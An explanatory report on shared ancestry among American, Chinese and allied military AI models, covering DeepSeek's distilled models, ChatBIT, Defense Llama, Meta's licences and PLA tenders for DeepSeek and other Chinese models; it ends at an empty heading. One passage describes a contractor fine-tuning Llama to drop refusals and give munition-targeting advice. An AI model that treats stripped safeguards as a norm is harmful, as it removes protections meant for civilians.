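# Model-lineage overlap between American, Chinese and allied national-security AI systems

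## What it means for two AI systems to share an ancestor

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Armed forces and intelligence agencies in the United States, China and allied countries are now using or testing such models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber work. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Adapting a model that a company has already trained is far cheaper. The original model is then the adapted model's parent, and it often has parents of its own. A model's lineage is the record of what went into it: the weights it started from, the text it learned from, and any outputs of other models used in its training. Two systems overlap when the same item appears in both records, even if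 the systems belong to rival governments.

Models with a common ancestor may make the same mistakes, so two governments that each consult one could misjudge a situation in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For two models in Meta's Llama family, one apparently built on the other, the figure was 97%. But accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies, so shared mistakes don't prove common ancestry. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much agreement counts as too much also depends on the analyst's choice of baseline. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude,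 OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini behaved in systematically different ways.

### From web text to a working system

Developers first gather an immense amount of text, largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. During pretraining, the model receives the corpus as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, and anyone who has the weight files can run the model and alter it.

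A base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, turns it into a chatbot, a coding tool, or a model trained on an army's staff procedures. Some of those examples may be synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. Both methods cost much less than pretraining. They adjust the existing weights rather than starting again, so traces of the base model remain. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that fine-tuning amplified a base model's existing tendencies more readily than it added new ones.

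The model then becomes part of a larger system with a chat window, filters, access to documents and perhaps other software tools. The product's name usually refers to this larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. The name of a government system may likewise not reveal which model it runs on.

Who can build on a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese families Qwen (from Alibaba) and DeepSeek. A closed model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, stays on the servers of its developer or a hosting company, and customers send it questions over a network.

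Secret work usually happens on isolated networks, which have no link to the internet. Open-weight models suit these networks because a user can download the files once, carry them across on a disk and start the model on local machines. In DeepSeek's published instructions for one of its mid-sized models, starting the model takes a single command, which splits it across two graphics processors. Once the user has the files on an isolated network, the developer cannot observe or stop the use, or recall the weights. A closed model can also run on an isolated network, but the developer or the host has to install it there, and so has to agree to serve the customer.

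### Weights, outputs and text

The closest form of overlap is shared weights. Two systems share weights when both start from the same base model, or when one starts from a descendant of the other. If the base is open-weight, nobody needs the developer's cooperation because the files are already public, and a licence that forbids some uses is only a legal obstacle. If the base is closed, a second party must either get the developer's consent or steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

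Systems can also share outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. This doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and design. The teacher's developer need not cooperate or even know, because a customer can save the answers of a closed model. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Developers can also train on another model's outputs unintentionally, because people post chatbot answers on web pages and the developers' crawlers collect them.

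The loosest kind of overlap is shared training text. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can both train on the same encyclopedia articles, news pages and computer code, often by way of Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. This is probably the most common overlap and the hardest to assess. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Shared web text, similar fine-tuning methods and similar architecture are all possible causes, and the study could not separate them. Most developers also disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can rarely check how much text two models have in common.

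### A mixed family: the R1-distilled Llama and Qwen models

DeepSeek's R1 release of 20 January 2025 contains all three kinds of overlap. The company published R1, a large model that works through a problem at length before answering, together with six smaller models (DeepSeek, 2025). It made the smaller models by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, all open-weight, on text that its own models had written.

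The largest of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, has about 70 billion weights. Meta pretrained a Llama base model in the United States, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and released it as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek downloaded that model and trained it further, so every weight in DeepSeek's model started from a value that Meta had set.

The small model's other line of descent starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, and then turned into R1 through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The small model received only text from this line. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes 804,745 training examples. About 600,000 are worked solutions to mathematics, code and logic problems, drawn from an intermediate version of R1 and filtered to keep only correct answers. The other 200,000 or so cover writing,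 translation and factual questions, and come largely from the data and methods behind an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total, while the corpus used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base was more than 3,000 times larger.

A weaker link can also form through text on the web. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They say they did not include this text on purpose, but that the base model may have picked up knowledge from other powerful models through it. If they are right, the lineage runs from an American company's outputs, through the open web, into a Chinese base model, and then through R1's outputs into American weights.

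A few billion tokens of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on hard reasoning problems, even though Meta's or Alibaba's pretraining used far more data. The DeepSeek team trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's 800,000 examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the teacher's outputs also changed the model's political or military judgement.

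The six models also show different kinds of overlap. If one agency runs Meta's original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and another runs DeepSeek's distilled version, their models share weights. A third agency's distilled Qwen model would share no weights with either, but it and the distilled Llama were both trained on R1's outputs. Calling any of these models simply American or Chinese leaves out these connections.

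None of this required much cooperation, because Meta and Alibaba had published their weights and DeepSeek allowed others to distil R1 in turn. DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but noted that the Llama versions derive from models under Meta's own licence. The programmer Simon Willison doubted at the time that the two licences were compatible. NVIDIA, the American chip company, lists both on its page for the smaller distilled Llama.

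### What each kind of document can prove

DeepSeek documented this family unusually well. Military systems are mostly secret, and the evidence about them comes from six kinds of document. Each bears on two separate questions, what a model descends from and whether anyone has put it into service. The table lists them from the strongest evidence of service to the weakest.

| Document | On lineage | On use |
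|---|---|---|
| Official report by a government on its own systems | Often silent about the model | A system is, or was, in service |
| Company disclosure | Which model the company supplied | A customer has access, seldom for what |
| Academic paper | Which model the researchers adapted, and how | A prototype ran in a laboratory |
| Tender | Which model a buyer asked for, if it named one | A buyer wanted the capability |
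| Patent | Which models an inventor had in mind | Almost nothing, as the invention need not exist |
| Model card | Which parents the developer declares | Nothing |

The order of papers and tenders is debatable, because a paper describes something that its authors built, while a tender comes from an organisation with a budget and a need. A government report in the top row is closer to an allegation when it covers a rival's systems, and it then deserves as much belief as the evidence published with it.

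Tenders are the richest public source on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The collection contains no classified documents. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so readers cannot easily check quotations against the originals. They also describe the PLA's deployment of AI as poorly understood. A tender that names a model is good evidence that some unit wanted it that month, but concluding that a working system exists takes at least one more inference, and usually several.

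The most useful source on a model's lineage is usually its model card, the descriptive page that a developer publishes beside the files, because it is often the only document that names a parent. Technical papers are the next most useful. Both are self-reported. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models there document no parent. Even careful cards can conflict. DeepSeek lists the Llama-3.1-8B base model as the parent of its smaller distilled Llama, while NVIDIA's page for the same file lists the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek is more likely to be right because it made the model, so someone who read only NVIDIA's page would probably add an extra step to the lineage.

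Some developers seem to omit a model's ancestry deliberately. In 2024 outsiders showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another project's model. In July 2025 an anonymous group published measurements pointing to Alibaba's Qwen as the source of a Pangu model from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and Huawei denied it. Statistical tests on weights can help settle such disputes if the tester has the weights, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that these tests cannot detect distillation. Evidence that a student model was trained on a teacher's outputs therefore comes mostly from what the student's developer admits or what the teacher's developer finds in its own records.

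The lack of a public record is weak evidence that an agency does not use a particular model. An agency can copy an open-weight model onto an isolated network without a contract with the developer, and may never publish a tender or a paper about it. The documented cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the agencies concerned can say how much higher the true number is.

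## Meta's Llama in Chinese military research and American defence

Researchers in both China and the United States have adapted Meta's Llama models for military work. The best-documented Chinese example is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a paper in a Chinese defence journal. Three of the six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two belong to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The grant acknowledged in the paper came from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, not a military programme.

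The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and websites. Existing chatbots invented too many facts to be trusted with this work, so the team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion weights and belongs to the first generation of Llama, which Meta released in February 2023.

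*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper when discussing low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A typical weight matrix in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, for example 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, which together hold about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many. If the ChatBIT team used this method, its model consists almost entirely of Meta's original weights.

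### What the ChatBIT test measured

The team put military questions to ChatBIT and to Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot. ChatBIT scored higher on four measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

All these measures score how much wording a model's answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1, in its basic form, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU takes the shares of the model's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, calculates their geometric mean, and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference.

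A wrong answer can score high on both ROUGE-1 and BLEU. If the reference is "the laboratory belongs to the Army" and a model answers "the laboratory belongs to the Navy", five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 83. BLEU uses the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, which are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76, so BLEU is 76.

A lead of two or three points therefore means that ChatBIT's wording was somewhat closer to the reference answers, which is weak support for the team's conclusion that the model is more accurate and reliable. The abstract gives the differences but not the scores behind them. If the reference answers came from the same collection as the training dialogues, part of the lead could also come from ChatBIT having learned their style. Cheung relays two examples that the developers chose for the paper. ChatBIT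 described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly where Vicuna did not, and it gave a fuller account of a Chinese method for rating weapons.

Vicuna was also a weak baseline. Its developers made it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on general conversations, so the test compared two fine-tuned versions of the same model. (A later version of Vicuna is based on Llama 2. If the team used that version, the two models were built from different Meta weights.) The result suggests that training on military dialogues helps a LLaMA model answer military questions, as one would expect. How ChatBIT would have compared with GPT-4 or the better Chinese models of 2024 is unknown.

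### Which Llama, and 90% of what?

ChatBIT became widely known through *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of 1 November 2024. In it, Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote that the team had used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta released this model in February 2023. These statements can't both be right, because Meta released the first LLaMA that February and its Llama 2 licence gives a release date of 18 July 2023 (Meta, 2023).

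Cheung makes a similar mistake, naming Llama 2 as the base but describing a model from early 2023 trained on one trillion tokens, which fits only the first LLaMA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) still gave the base as "Llama-2-13b" the following July. The researchers who built ChatBIT wrote LLaMA-13B in both the Chinese and English abstracts. The distinction matters for lineage because Meta pretrained the two generations separately and released them under different terms.

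The other confusion comes from Pomfret and Pang's statement that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The percentage describes the models ChatBIT beat, but a quick reader could take it to mean that ChatBIT was at about GPT-4's level. Cheung applies the figure to Vicuna alone. Vicuna's developers had made a different claim, that it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, and had used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The ChatBIT abstract doesn't mention GPT-4. No published result supports the idea that the PLA had a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best.

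### Evidence of use by the PLA

Nothing public shows that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang found no statement in the paper about whether anyone had used it, and the paper mentions strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions only as future uses to explore. According to Cheung, the model's developers at the Academy of Military Science thought it was ready for military question-answering and operational support. When the paper appeared in June 2024, ChatBIT's base model was sixteen months old and two generations behind. ChatBIT seems to have been an experiment by a small, partly military team using a free model.

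Other Chinese institutions ran similar experiments. Researchers at AVIC, a large state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the score for jamming strategy by about 25–31% in one simulation. A group at the arms maker NORINCO worked with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on simulated troops for training exercises. Police researchers studied using Llama to summarise reports and classify incidents. The military projects are simulations and studies, although Cheung lists them under a heading that calls the models "deployed". They show that Chinese defence researchers found Llama useful to experiment with in 2023 and 2024.

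### Why Meta's ban on military use did not hold

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang, "Any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized". Their report quotes a ban on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", wording that also appears in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. LLaMA-13B came with Meta's older, stricter *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which permitted only non-commercial research and prohibited using the model or its output for "military purposes" or surveillance. A chatbot for military intelligence would very likely violate those terms.

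Meta had few ways to act on the breach. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta cannot see how anyone uses a downloaded model, so it depends on users to disclose what they do, as the ChatBIT team did by publishing. A breach ends the licence automatically, but any lawsuit under the agreement must go to courts in San Mateo County, California, which a Chinese military institute could ignore. It is also unclear whether the team ever accepted the terms. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the files online within about a week.

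Meta's licences also contain a labelling rule that ought to help trace lineage. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta did not let developers train other models on Llama's outputs. From Llama 3.1 onwards it does, if the new model's name begins with "Llama". But the rule applies only when a developer distributes the model, so an agency that keeps a model to itself need not label it.

Meta also defended itself by arguing, in a statement printed by Fortune (2024), that the role of one "outdated" version of its model was irrelevant because China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

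Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, since it compares a fine-tuning dataset with a pretraining corpus. LLaMA-13B had already been trained on the trillion tokens, so the team benefited from them. A small fine-tuning dataset can still add a lot, as it did for DeepSeek's distilled models. The point about Chinese alternatives has held up better. If Meta had never published LLaMA, the same researchers could have run much the same experiment on a Chinese model within a year or so.

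### Llama in American defence

Three days after the Reuters report, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. He named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and IBM was offering it to agencies that run their own data centres. At least one of the partners had begun work long before the ChatBIT story, although the timing of the announcement makes it look like a response.

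That partner was Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and its model was Defense Llama. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), the company had spent about a year configuring and fine-tuning it from Llama 3. Scale wanted the model to answer questions about warfare, which commercial developers train their chatbots to avoid. Those chatbots kept avoiding them even when military planners asked on classified networks. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, described an officer in an exercise who asks for help and is told to seek a diplomatic solution.

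Scale AI fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to fix the tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened building while sparing a civilian site nearby. Defense Llama gave a long answer about the factors to weigh, while a commercial model shown alongside it declined to answer. The demonstration showed that Scale AI had removed the refusals, but the company published no test of whether the advice was good.

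The evidence that Defense Llama was used is better than for ChatBIT, though it comes from the seller. Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, already had the model on certain networks, but declined to say which networks or units. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the project as a collaboration with Meta and offers the model for use in command systems and intelligence tools. As far as company disclosures can establish, customers had access to the model and some were experimenting with it.

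Meta's public policy for Llama 3 still prohibits military use, but Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask for exceptions, which it considers case by case. An American contractor and a PLA institute can therefore download identical files under the same published terms, though the contractor has permission to use them for defence.

### Allied access and later American projects

Within weeks, Meta extended the offer to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions. Permission to use Llama is little evidence that allies use it, although some allied governments have sponsored national models built on it.

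In September 2025 Meta also published its fullest account of American defence use of Llama (Meta, 2025). US Special Operations Command had worked with a start-up, Legion Intelligence, on SOFChat, a command-wide chat platform that includes Llama. EdgeRunner AI had built a Llama-based model that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. Lockheed Martin had used Llama to build an assistant for engineers who write code for a military flight simulator. Meta claims that SOFChat users produce intelligence reports 18 times faster but does not explain how this was measured.

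It is tempting to put these projects next to ChatBIT and conclude that the two militaries run the same weights. The best-documented projects don't support that, because they start from different base models:

| Base model | Chinese military research | American defence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (February 2023) | ChatBIT | – |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | AVIC's jamming study, NORINCO's simulated troops | – |
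| Llama 3 (April 2024) | – | Defense Llama |
| Llama, unspecified version | – | SOFChat, EdgeRunner's model, Lockheed Martin's assistant |

Meta pretrained Llama 3 from scratch, so Defense Llama did not inherit its weights from the model that became ChatBIT. The two base models share a developer, a broadly similar design and probably a good deal of web training text. Defense Llama and ChatBIT are therefore less closely related than ChatBIT and the original Vicuna. American and Chinese military systems could easily share the same base model, since one of the American projects may run on Llama 2 or a PLA unit may have downloaded Llama 3, but no public document establishes this.

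It is also uncertain whether any of the American systems is still running in late 2026. The September 2025 account appears to be the latest public evidence for SOFChat and the others, and there is little about Defense Llama after its launch. Scale AI's announcement is still online, but that does not show that the system is in use. The lack of recent information is weak evidence that these projects have ended, but the public record does not support citing them as current systems.

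### The end of the Llama line

Meta has since stopped developing Llama, the family that all these projects started from. The newest generation it lists is Llama 4, and the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) took effect on 5 April 2025. The company then spent heavily on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and brought in Alexandr Wang, who had launched Defense Llama as head of Scale AI. The division's models are called Muse, and Meta at first kept the main one, Muse Spark, closed.

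Meta moved only partly away from open weights. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models for laptops. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark, so anyone who downloads Glimmer gets a model that learned from a closed one. In an accompanying essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States should aim for the world's best open models instead of restricting access to foreign ones.

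Two months later the company published a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta still keeps a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

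Llama's old weights still work for the agencies that built on them, but there is no Llama 5 to move to, so these agencies can either stay on an ageing base or switch to another model family. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open lists no Llama model as a parent, so switching to Muse would probably start a new lineage.

The new licences do not obviously make military use harder. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no clause against military use, though *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, mentions a separate usage policy. Muse Spark Open has its own licence with some commercial limits. Meta says the full model fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, which a university laboratory in Beijing could easily afford. A team there could adapt it much as the ChatBIT team adapted LLaMA-13B, and Meta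 would again have trouble finding out. Chinese military researchers now have less reason to do this, because Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models of their own, which PLA buyers have come to prefer.

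## Chinese models in People's Liberation Army purchasing records

Most of the evidence that PLA buyers prefer Chinese models comes from the PLA's public procurement website, which carries about 25,000 notices a day. Requests that name a language model are a tiny share of these. Several groups of researchers have searched the notices using different methods and covering different months, so their counts can't simply be added together.

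### Requests and contracts in 2023 and 2024

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has the largest collection, about 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues analysed. They searched a larger body of PLA documents by keyword, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to select those about AI and translate them into English, and then read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition of AI includes driverless vehicles and virtual-reality equipment. They chose not to count requests by technique, so it is unclear how many involved a language model.

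One PLA buyer wanted a language model to gather online material about people the PLA might try to influence. Another wanted a system to spot early signs of an epidemic in online data. As CSET describes these requests, neither buyer named a model.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers a later stage of buying, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. An award notice shows only that the PLA chose a supplier.

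### American models in patents and one tender

The best account of which models the PLA was considering in this period is *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the American security company Recorded Future. Haver drew on PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' websites, and concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese models.

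Most of the evidence on foreign models comes from 2024 patent applications. An institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English websites. In its application, the institute mentioned Llama and BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international BigScience project, alongside the Chinese families ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, referred repeatedly to two small Llama models in an application on processing satellite imagery.

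Some of these mentions are weak evidence that a model was used. Another institute of the academy listed GPT-4, Claude and three Google DeepMind models, Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, in an application on summarising intelligence. DeepMind never released those three, so the list looks more like a survey of the field than a list of tools the inventors had used. There is firmer evidence for a closed American model in a June 2024 application, in which the academy's War Research Institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to fine-tune a model that turns online reports of political and economic events into structured data.

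Procurement records add only one hint of an American model. In August 2024 a research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned arms maker, asked for tools to prepare training text, including one that would let staff score a model's answers through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology, but it may only have been specifying a format. Many developers, including DeepSeek, copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that software written for one model works with another.

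This tender is one of only three likely purchases of generative AI for intelligence work that Haver found among hundreds of references in the records. Haver counted another fifteen as plausible. A second likely purchase is an epidemic-warning system, which had a winning bidder by December 2024. Its wording in the records matches the request that Probasco and colleagues describe, so both studies almost certainly include the same project.

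DataExa, a private contractor that lists several PLA branches as clients, was showing a military chatbot that ran on ChatGLM as early as November 2023. ChatGLM is a Chinese open-weight model family from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company Zhipu, although DataExa's development platform also included the foreign models Llama and BLOOM. In October 2024, a research academy belonging to NORINCO applied to patent a military model built on ChatGLM, which it planned to fine-tune on data from spies, intercepted signals, satellites and public sources.

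### The turn to DeepSeek in 2025

The first procurement document naming DeepSeek that Haver found dates from February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. By late May there were more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry records, far more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. (Probasco and colleagues also mention requests for DeepSeek's models, although their collection ends in December 2024. Either they found an earlier document than Haver did, or they had a later one in mind.)

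Two more counts followed in October. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen (The Jerusalem Post, 2025; Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung and Lau, 2025), found dozens of separate documents in six months.

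The counts are closer than they look because Haver's 150 includes repeated mentions in the same document and covers state arms makers as well as the PLA, while Reuters counted only what its reporters had seen. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, and the two sets may overlap because Jamestown had given Reuters its study in advance. The PLA probably published at least a few dozen requests for DeepSeek-based tools in 2025 and far fewer for any other model.

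CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick (2026) have since described some of these requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, extract key information, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" equipment. Only the first of these requests resembles the work ChatBIT's developers had in mind.

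Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that has clearance for classified projects and sells machines with Huawei chips. Because the model's weights are free, these suppliers sell the equipment and software that go with it.

The strongest evidence that the PLA actually received such a system is the 2024 annual report of TRS, a Beijing data company. TRS reported that in April 2024, well before R1 made DeepSeek famous, it adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation of its own model. It derived a version for open-source intelligence and lists NUDT, the PLA's National Defence University and several unnamed defence departments as customers. On this basis, Haver considers it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. Haver warns that suppliers like TRS have reason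 to exaggerate how well their products work, but a named customer in an annual report is better evidence of use than any of the tenders.

### The House committees' records

The newest records come from Congress. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported on a joint investigation that they had begun in April. They were mainly interested in American companies that use Chinese models, but they also examined PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them:

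| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, open to local adaptation | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May | Models for writing software and building AI agents, on an internal network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July | A local system to draft medical records, check their quality and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
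| 10 July | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

GLM is Zhipu's main model family and the successor to ChatGLM. Kimi is made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, and MiniMax models are made by the Shanghai company of the same name. IANS does not give a year for the May and July notices. The order of its account suggests 2026, which is very plausible for the May notice because Moonshot did not release its first large open-weight Kimi model, K2, until July 2025.

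In January the PLA was buying servers that had to support development with two model families, which does not show that it had chosen either for the command system. The May document is a request for comments, which a buyer issues to get suppliers' views before inviting bids. It is weaker evidence of a purchase than an ordinary tender but more interesting for lineage, because the buyer wanted all four families at once. A PLA unit that can switch between four models may have no fixed base model, and a document that names one would then be accurate only until the unit switched.

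The five notices are also not a representative sample. The committees' Republican chairmen wanted Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and the notices in their report support that case. The notices are, however, consistent with what CSET and Recorded Future had found independently. The main change is that the records now name more Chinese models than in 2025, when DeepSeek was almost the only one.

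### One cyber range or two?

A cyber range is a closed copy of a computer network on which people practise attacking and defending. In the notice of 10 July, the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on such a range. The same two phrases appear in a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province, which wanted a cyber range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". McFaul and Bresnick quoted both phrases from that earlier notice in April 2026.

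The two notices probably concern the same project. PLA units often publish several documents about one purchase, and CSET's collection includes statements of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders. If the House notice dates from July 2025, it could easily be a later stage of the Anhui purchase. If it dates from July 2026, the unit may have been very slow, or a second unit may have copied the specification. Without a project number or buyer's name in the House notice, it is safer to count one cyber range. Either way, the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

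### The visits to Zhipu

In a separate annex on Zhipu, the committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

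In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. Here the judgement is only that a channel exists. IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and nothing it reports from the annex shows that the bureau uses GLM. Nobody needs to visit Zhipu to obtain its open-weight models, so if the visits did concern AI, the bureau probably wanted something it could not download, such as help with adapting a model or early access to a new one. This is a guess, but it would mean a closer relationship than any of the tenders indicate.

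### Why the PLA asks for open weights

At least two of the five notices specify a local or internal network, where an open-weight model can run without its developer's involvement. The PLA can therefore use the model on patient files or military source code, and PLA engineers can fine-tune it on documents that must stay on site.

Running a closed model at a secret site would require its developer's help. That rules out closed American models, and even a Chinese developer would have to send staff or equipment into the site. Open weights also make it easy to request four model families, because the buyer needs enough hardware and a common interface but not four agreements with developers.

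Running a model on an isolated network also makes it harder to keep its information current, because the model cannot search the web and users must supply every new document themselves. *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, argued in August 2024 that large models can only draw on what they learned in training and cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. Haver summarises the article but does not link it to isolated networks.

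### The debate inside the PLA

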